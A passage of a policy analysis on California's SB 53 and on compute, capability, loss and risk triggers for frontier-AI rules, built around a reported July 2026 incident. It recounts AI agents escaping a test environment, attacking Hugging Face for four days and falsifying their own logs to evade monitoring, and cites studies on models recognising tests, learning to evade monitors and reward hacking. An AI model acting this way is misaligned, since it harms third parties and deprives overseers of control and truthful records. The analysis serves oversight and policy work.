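SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's copy of the statute lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
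- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The provision on weights does not apply, because the agents were looking for test answers, not weights, and nobody has reported an injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but the provision on loss of control also requires an injury.

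The provision on catastrophic risk depends on the law's definition of that risk, which has two parts. The first lists types of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. Both describe the July events almost exactly. The second requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. Nothing made public suggests that Hugging Face's losses came near $1 billion. Smaller harm from the listed conduct probably does not count as a catastrophic risk materialising, because the statute defines the risk as a risk of harm on that scale, though a lawyer might argue that any harm from such conduct should count.

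The provision on deception comes closest to covering the case, and it requires no harm. Agents that fake their own logs appear to be deceiving their developer to evade its monitoring. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Pho also says the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation. But the exclusion is narrower than these accounts suggest. It appears only in this provision and applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the filters off invites a model to defeat any controls it meets.

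It is also unclear whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". A four-day unsupervised attack on another company is some evidence that it did, but the statute gives no way to measure the increase, so a court could reasonably decide either way. The state announced its conclusion on 10 August, before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs.

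### Which reason was enough?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow could have meant the threshold for harm or the threshold of 10^26 operations that defines a frontier model. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This suggests that the state was referring to the kind of incident, and so to the harm threshold.

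Others gave different explanations:

| Reason | Who gave it | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody died or suffered injury, and losses were below $1 billion | California Assembly; KQED; probably the state | Yes, except under the provision on deception |
| The models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train | Sam McCandlish of Anthropic | Yes, if it is true of every model involved |
| The models were still in training or evaluation | Implied by OpenAI's request for changes | No |
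| The attack took place during an evaluation | KQED; Pho | No, because the exclusion is limited to some deception |

If McCandlish's explanation is right, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law requires reports only about frontier models and merely encourages them about others. But Anthropic doesn't know how much compute its competitors use, and OpenAI has not published totals for the two models. If even one of them passed 10^26 operations, the compute threshold would not have excused OpenAI.

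OpenAI would not have been exempt for an unreleased model either. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. One of the two models was also publicly available. However, a model partway through training may not count as a frontier model until its training has used more than 10^26 operations.

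California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The governor's official summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends expanding incident reporting after "dozens" of cases in which models escaped their test environments. That remedy fits the state's explanation better than McCandlish's, because it would change what developers must report.

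### What a report would have changed

Even if SB 53 had applied, the public would not have learned of the break-in from the state. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information each year, starting in January 2027. OpenAI published its own account eight days after the attack ended, within the 15 days the law allows for incident reports.

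An earlier warning would have been more useful. If SB 53 had required a report whenever a model left its test environment, and if the activity OpenAI noticed in May was such a case, the state would have had a report by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It is uncertain what OpenAI recognised in May, and investigators did not look into it.

This matters for SB 53's main purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes as producing evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers neither act too early on guesses nor too late. Near misses provide such evidence with the least harm, but a definition that normally requires death or injury excludes them. The report therefore recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

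Large developers send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These should have given some warning, because the risks they cover include a model circumventing oversight. The summaries are confidential too, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had foreseen anything like the July attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

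### What each side asked for

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potentially serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

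The word "could" removes the need for harm, so this wording would cover Hugging Face and probably Anthropic's three cases. But it requires both a break-in and a threat to confidential information, so an agent that took a hospital's computers offline without being able to read any records might not be covered. OpenAI's amendment also keeps the term "frontier model", so if McCandlish is right about the compute, the amendment would not cover the incident that prompted it.

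Asking for monitoring is sensible because the developers in these cases were slow to see what their models had done. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and Anthropic found its own cases only by reviewing old logs.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive who thinks large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI did incur real costs when it paused some internal work on a model called Astra until it had stronger controls, and it said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Still, Kimura's objection is weak against a rule limited to models above 10^26 FLOP, because a company that can pay for such a training run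 can probably pay to monitor its tests. An unmonitored test can also harm others whatever the size of the developer.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, argues that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Its duties would have begun before training, and it would have required a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to LegiPlex, which tracks legislation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigned for SB 53, thinks mandatory audits could have led companies to prevent such losses of control.

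The audit requirement is the strongest part of this argument, because METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's permission to study the break-in. OpenAI chose the dates and excluded its own conduct from the study. A legally appointed auditor would not have had to accept those limits. The shutdown duty would have mattered less, because OpenAI would first have had to notice that something was wrong.

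Wiener's argument has the same weakness as OpenAI's request. SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so if neither of OpenAI's models reached it, the earlier bill probably would not have covered them either. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom against SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so, and Khanna prefers a federal regulator.

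California's November report goes further than OpenAI or SB 1047. Four outside experts advised on it, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political philosopher Rob Reich. It recommends that:

- the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI companies;
- independent bodies test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies report more kinds of incident and have verified procedures for shutting models down, and the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
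- the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Independent checks during development would have applied to the July test, and wider reporting would have applied to the events OpenAI noticed beforehand. The shutdown power depends on both, because the state cannot stop a model it doesn't know is loose. Limits on recursive self-improvement address a different danger from the one at Hugging Face. Applying the baseline to all companies would remove the doubt about compute, but it would hold thousands of firms whose models could not carry out such an attack to the same standards, unless the standards varied with the risk.

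The recommendations are not yet law. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Can release still serve as an anchor?

Under SB 53, a model's release determines when its developer must tell the public about it, though release did not determine whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. This timing makes sense if outsiders first encounter a model on the day of its release, but Hugging Face encountered one of OpenAI's models before then.

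A model may also be more dangerous during testing than after release. OpenAI had removed, for testing, the filters that its customers' copies have. Guru said that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked its three cases. A report timed to the release therefore describes the model with its safeguards in place, after the riskiest testing is over.

Some of the strongest models may never be released. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its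 releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's own index is firmer evidence of a gap than the employees' fears, which are opinions. On that index, which Kaplan published, the company's unreleased November model scored seven points above its best public one. If companies do keep such models in-house, SB 53 would require public reports on the models they consider safe enough to sell but not on those they consider too dangerous.

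A legislature could move the duty to an earlier event. SB 53 already requires large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively internally", though it does not define the phrase. The trigger could be the first extensive internal use, or the first test that gives a model hacking tools with its safeguards off. Only the developer would know when either happened, whereas anyone can see a release. The law's criteria for good definitions include whether others can check them, so an earlier trigger would need inspectors or auditors to work well.

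Tying rules to a model's release still works well for rules that tell customers what they are buying, but not for rules about catastrophic risk, because a model can attack a third party before it is released or without ever being released. Redefining "deploy" would not change that.

### Drafting or technical change

SB 53's incident definition did not cover the break-in, mainly because of its drafting. The legislature had foreseen such conduct, since the bill's findings mention AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, but it set the required harm so high that the first well-documented case fell short. Lawmakers had amended the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis. They could fix the definition by changing a condition, for example by making any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems reportable, whatever the damage.

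SB 53's yearly review will not fix this, because it does not cover the definition of an incident. A spokesperson for Newsom responded to criticism in September by saying that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true of the rules on who is covered, but even there the review can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised this dependence on the legislature eight months before the break-in.

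Technical change played a larger part in the failure of rules tied to a model's release. A chatbot under test could give a dangerous answer, but only the tester would read it. An agent that can work for days on the open internet can harm strangers during a test. Agents can also falsify the records a developer would use to discover an incident, so a redrafted incident rule would depend on monitoring.

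OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell whether all the models involved were below the law's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If they all were, California would have to both redefine an incident and lower the threshold, for example to the 10^25 FLOP that Anthropic proposes, for the law to cover a repeat of the July attack.

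## Could rules be triggered by measured capability instead?

A legislature could instead make duties begin when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's training totals, even if it published them, would not reveal how well its models can hack. Anthropic proposes a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in its framework but accepts that lawmakers may eventually need a capability trigger. A test result doesn't depend on how the model acquired the ability, so a distilled model that can break into a server would count whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. The drawback is that a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and the result depends on how they do it.

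### Thresholds for one dangerous ability

The most direct design specifies a dangerous ability, a test for it and a threshold score. A developer can write such thresholds into the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them.

The 41 software-attack tasks that the American and British institutes gave to Kimi K3 show how a capability trigger could work. Suppose a rule applied to any model that ran code of its choice on the target in at least ten of the tasks. Kimi K3 never did, and the best closed models averaged 20, so the threshold would separate them easily.

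Models near the threshold would be harder to classify. A model with a 24% chance on each of the 41 tasks will succeed on ten on average, but a single run will produce between 7 and 13 successes about 80% of the time. Whether the rule covered that model would be close to a coin toss. Averaging five runs would more than halve the spread, so the rule has to specify how many runs to average.

Other abilities are much harder to score. The leading companies worry most about AI speeding up AI research, because models could then improve their successors with little human oversight. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators with extensive access examined how far this had gone. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish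 its overall conclusions about risk, but it said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. A threshold on research acceleration would therefore depend on expert judgement that the public could not check, though a regulator with a duty of confidentiality could at least see the evidence.

The cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified. This prevents developers from training towards the questions, but it also makes it harder for a developer to predict whether the government will treat its model as a "covered frontier model".

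### Designation by a regulator

The European Commission can place a model in the EU's strictest class without requiring a fixed score. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including a model's autonomy and access to tools. The Commission could therefore designate a strong model below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1.

This flexibility makes designation the easiest of these designs to adapt to new training methods, but also the least predictable for developers. It also works only if the Commission hears about the model in time. A developer below the compute threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, and if it publishes the weights, thousands of people will have copied them by the time a designation arrives a month later. Designation therefore works better for correcting a threshold than for replacing one.

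### Limits on a composite index

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI. An index of this kind treats general ability as a hidden quantity that explains a model's scores, much as IQ does for people. A common formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because the formula estimates difficulty separately from ability, it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

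Lifland and colleagues propose that the US government use an index like the ECI to help slow down AI development. In one of their options, companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else, including training stronger models. The government would adjust these percentages if the index showed that models were improving too fast or too slowly. The index should include private benchmarks, which are harder to train for, and outsiders should be able to test models that companies use only internally.

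A capability index is less precise than a compute total. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an uncertainty range from 151.54 to 158.38. The best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year, so that range covers about five months of progress. If the legal limit were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether Gemini 3 Pro had passed it. A cautious legislature could apply the limit to the top of the range, which for this model would bring the duties forward by about three months.

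The bigger problem is that an average can hide large differences in a dangerous skill, such as the gap in hacking between Kimi K3 and the best closed models. A law aimed at a specific danger such as cyberattacks therefore needs a test for that danger, though an index is a reasonable trigger for a law that targets the most advanced models or is meant to slow progress in general.

### Compute first, then a test

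In a two-stage scheme, models above a compute threshold must be tested, and the heavier duties apply only to those that reach a certain score. Heim and Koessler had this scheme in mind when they called compute an initial filter.

The legislature can set the compute threshold much lower than it could in a single-stage law, because a harmless model above the threshold only has to take a test. AISI's long simulated attack cost about $46 in computation with GLM-5.2. If each of the 41 hacking tasks cost that much, ten full runs would cost about $19,000, less than 1% of the roughly $3 million that a training run of 10^25 FLOP now costs. Staff time and tests for biological risks would add to this, but the total could still be small compared with the cost of training.

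A filter at 10^25 would probably select the Claude models that a threshold of 10^26 misses. A filter at 3×10^24 would also select DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, but regulators would then have many more results to check.

No affordable filter would find every dangerous model. A small company that distils a strong teacher into a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would never have to test that model. Giving a regulator the power to designate models would help, because it could then require a test of any model that seemed unexpectedly strong.

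### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed a measure that developers can take before a model has finished training. Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better. Log-perplexity is another name for this loss, so a limit on one also limits the other.

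Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would voluntarily agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. No law discussed here uses pretraining loss.

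According to 机器之心, Pachocki chose it because it captures broad ability in one number and does not max out as ordinary benchmarks do. His other reasons were that it may give warning of abilities nobody has yet thought to test, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may bring its own risks.

OpenAI also published its models' log-perplexity on a fixed set of text from its internal codebase that it had kept out of their training. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心 with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

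| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | Not known |

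OpenAI reported that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the data for METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the newer rate, compared with nearly a year and a half at the older one.

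The newer rate may not last. In the forum thread *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), gw argued that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, the sudden fall is a one-off, and a limit set by extrapolating from it might take effect much later than its designers expected.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the three Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025, and then to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. The unreleased November model reached 0.225. These values are much lower than OpenAI's only because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

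The first drawback is that loss does not reflect the capability that reinforcement learning adds, as the table shows for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

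OpenAI's data support Kaplan on this point even without Anthropic's index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses though they were almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have largely missed the arrival of reasoning models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had criticised frontier AI laws for assuming that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced abilities. A limit on pretraining loss depends on a similar assumption.

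The second drawback is that a company can make its model's loss look worse without harming the product. Kaplan's examples include changing how fast the model learns at the end of pretraining, and training it on a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this costs the company almost nothing. To look weak on a general index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

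The third drawback is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment awards points in a flawed way, the model learns to chase points, and more training strengthens the habit.

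Anthropic also published misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four models that went through the later training stages together. The scores fell as the base models became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

This is the weakest of Kaplan's three arguments. The evidence covers only four models from one company, so the effect of a better base can't be separated from other differences between them. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have scored low partly because it behaved well when it knew. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary. Kaplan also accepted that better base models bring a risk of their own, because as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan expects AI monitors to improve along with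 the models they watch, and thinks that restraining pretraining alone would be riskier.

### How much would a loss limit slow progress?

Pachocki had anticipated part of this criticism. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems he raised: loss is hard to compare between companies, it does not translate into practical tests, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

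Models from different companies are hard to compare partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each makes a total error of 200. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the first model has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a dataset for all the companies to use.

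They are more worried about manipulation. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would notice that, but subtler versions could work. If a developer trained its model to give one token in every thousand a probability of e^−100, the average loss would rise by about 0.1, enough to take a model from 0.76 to 0.86, close to GPT-4.5. Auditors could examine the training code, or train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. But some cases would be hard to judge, since a company may have good reasons to train a model on a different goal.

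Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would still improve under a limit on loss. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. By this estimate, a limit on loss would at most halve the rate of progress, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75% of the original speed. A gain of 20 points would take about three years instead of one and a half.

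This result is the best available answer to Kaplan's first objection, because it shows that loss misses a lot but not everything. It is still a rough guide to the leading companies. If they could no longer improve pretraining, they would presumably put more effort into the later stages of training, and Ivanov warns that the result might not carry over to their models. He also tested whether OpenAI had distorted its curve by testing on computer code. For the open models, using web pages or other text instead made little difference.

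Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its problems, but prefer other ways of slowing development. They think current base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers and could then design stronger models. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If someone stole those methods, or the companies abandoned the limit, progress could catch up quickly. They propose also limiting research on pretraining algorithms, which would be much harder to police than a single number.

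### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: a general index such as the ECI after all training ends, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting such evaluators.

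This combination deals with the first drawback, since a general index would have flagged o3. It also reduces the incentive to shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because progress in either stage would raise the index. But the index is easier to manipulate than Kaplan suggests. A company could sell a model with excellent tools and report its score without them. Even an honest company can produce index scores that aren't comparable, as Anthropic did when it tested its own models and OpenAI's in different configurations. The evaluators would need to specify the configuration.

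Testing whether a model can evade monitors measures a danger directly, but the result may not last. An August 2025 study in METR's *Notes* found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors. Two months later, METR researchers found that small models could learn to evade larger ones. In April 2026, a small amount of extra training raised models' ability to control their written reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike those in the training. A model that cannot evade monitors when tested may therefore learn to do so with a little more training. Evaluators should include that training in the test.

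The plan also gives evaluators time to work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a number of days before using a new frontier model to develop stronger AI. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer delay, perhaps nine months after training. Days may be enough to run an index and a set of hacking tests, but probably not to do the kind of study that METR did at Anthropic.

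### Problems with measurement

**Budgets and scaffolds.** A model's score depends on how much computation it may use and what tools it has. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress. Three showed an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed none. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have a related hypothesis for why the loss of OpenAI's models fell so quickly in 2026 without a matching jump in index scores. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the indexes let them use as many as they need.

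A law can deal with much of this problem by specifying a generous test budget and several scaffolds, and counting the best result. The budget should exceed what an attacker would spend today, because costs fall quickly. At the slower of Ruiloba Portilla's two rates, a result that costs $1,000 now would cost about $37 in a year. A test capped at $37 would therefore miss the ability until next year, when almost anyone could afford it.

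Benchmarks can also overstate what a model can do. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark. A safety threshold based on overstated scores would usually cover a few models too many. Overstatement is less of a problem in hacking, where an attack that works in a realistic test is likely to work outside it.

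Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In a study in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This is a serious problem for any rule based on how well a model behaves, since a model could behave well only when it recognises a test.

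The study is weaker evidence against thresholds based on ability, because it shows that models can recognise ability tests, not that they deliberately do badly on them. The developer has a more obvious motive for a low score, especially if crossing a threshold would delay a release. Evaluators can make it harder to hide an ability by briefly training the model on similar tasks, but this requires much deeper access than a customer has. More realistic tests also help, but the July break-in shows that such tests need strong isolation.

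Nobody can measure a model before it exists, and by then somebody can steal its weights. This is a fatal flaw for a treaty that aims to prevent dangerous models. It matters less for a law on safeguards, which can require the developer to test partly trained versions and prohibit internal use until it has the results. Loss is useful here because developers can measure it during pretraining, before most of the later training that makes a model good at hacking. But passing an early test is weak evidence about the finished model, as o3's progress from GPT-4o's base shows.

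A developer should know whether a law will apply before it spends millions of dollars on training. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods of forecasting agents' performance. Some predicted scores directly from training compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and converted it into scores on specific tasks. Forecasts of loss are fairly reliable, but predictions of particular abilities from loss are not. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss.

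Two-stage laws solve most of this problem. The developer knows from its planned compute that it will have to test the model. Only the result is uncertain, and the developer can budget for the possibility that the heavier duties will apply. Drug companies already accept similar uncertainty about whether a medicine will pass its trials.

### Which designs survive the four shifts

| Design | Reasoning models | Open weights | Distillation | Agents |
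|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for one ability | Yes, if the test budget is generous | Only for tests before publication | Yes | Partly |
| Designation by a regulator | Yes, if it learns of the model | Only if it acts before publication | Yes, if it learns of the model | Partly |
| Limit on a composite index | Yes, if the test budget is generous | Only for tests before publication | Yes, but may miss a specific skill | Partly |
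| Compute filter, then tests | Only for models above the filter | Only for tests before publication | Not for students below the filter | Partly |
| Limit on pretraining loss | No | Only for measurements before publication | Mostly no | No |

Direct tests of ability are most useful for distilled and reasoning models, because distillation and reasoning weaken the link between training compute and ability more than the other shifts do. But a law still has to specify who must run the tests. Requiring them only from large companies would miss a start-up with a strong distilled model, just as a compute threshold would, while requiring them from everyone would cover thousands of harmless models.

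A limit on pretraining loss is the least effective trigger. Reasoning and scaffolds can make a model more capable without changing its loss, and a developer can measure a base model's loss and then fine-tune the model on another model's answers. But loss does reflect better pretraining algorithms, which training compute does not, so it is useful for tracking leading developers and for deciding which base models to examine before reinforcement learning begins.

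Open weights weaken every design because a published model cannot be withdrawn. Outsiders can measure such a model more easily than a closed one, as in Ivanov's study, but their results come too late, so the developer has to test before publication.

For agents, the tests can cover a model's ability in several scaffolds, including ones with powerful tools, but not the permissions a customer later gives an agent or how agents behave when different companies connect them to one another.

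## Could rules be triggered by risk, use or developer size instead?

A hacking test can show whether a model can break into a server, but not how likely anyone is to use it that way, what work a customer will give it, or how well its developer guards it. Legislators could base duties on those facts instead. A risk threshold sets the highest tolerable probability of a given harm. A use-based trigger depends on what a system is for or how many people use it, and an entity-based trigger depends on the size of the developer. Officials can also decide case by case with no fixed trigger, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

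### Risk thresholds

Other industries already limit risk directly. Under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a plant's risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed similar limits for AI companies. A company might have to show that its model does not raise the probability of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points.

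A risk limit stated in deaths or dollars lets a regulator hold hacking and biological weapons to the same standard. Capability thresholds that experts choose separately for each danger may be strict for one and lax for another. A company that sets its limit beforehand also cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Because the limit leaves the choice of safeguards open, the rule does not go out of date when better ones appear.

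The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets a minimum severity for catastrophic risk but no minimum probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". One developer could therefore treat a yearly chance of one in 1,000 as immaterial while another treated one in a million as material.

The difficulty with adding a probability is that somebody has to estimate it. A simple estimate of the yearly deaths that a model adds through biological attacks is:

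R = N × u × s × D

N is the number of groups that attempt an attack in a year, u is the share of those groups that use the model, s is how much the model adds to a group's chance of success, and D is the number of deaths from a successful attack. The values below are invented.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting an attack each year (N) | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Share that use the model (u) | 3% | 10% | 30% |
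| Added chance of success (s), in percentage points | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Deaths from a successful attack (D) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected extra deaths a year (R) | 0.09 | 100 | 90,000 |

Each input is uncertain by at most a factor of ten in either direction, but the highest result is a million times the lowest. These extremes are unlikely because all four inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, R has a 90% chance of lying between about 3 and 4,000, a spread of more than a thousandfold.

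Suppose the legal limit is ten expected deaths a year. The middle estimate is ten times that, so the company would have to add safeguards. But if the company used half the middle value for every input, which is still well within each input's range, the estimate would fall to about six deaths and the model would pass. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to choose low values like these. They suggest having separate assessors estimate separate stages of an attack, and having regulators check the work. Regulators would need to take part anyway, because companies know what their models can do but governments hold the intelligence about who might attack.

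Choosing the limit is also hard. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues surveyed, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Even the lowest values in the table give a yearly chance of about one in 11,000 of an attack on that scale, 90 times the most permissive of these limits. A regulator could allow more risk because AI may bring larger benefits, but would then have to weigh benefits such as medical advances against deaths.

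Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mostly on capability tests until risk estimates improve. In the example, a limit of ten deaths and the middle values for N, u and D would allow the model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to a group's chance of success. The company would then look for the test result at which a model starts to add that much. No experiment of practical size could detect such a small increase directly, so evaluators would have to measure how much the model helps with steps towards an attack and judge the combined effect.

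Risk can justify a rule but is a poor trigger for it, because a company can't use a risk threshold to determine in advance whether the law applies. A risk threshold can still justify the score on a hacking test at which a company must strengthen its safeguards.

### What a system is for, and how many people use it

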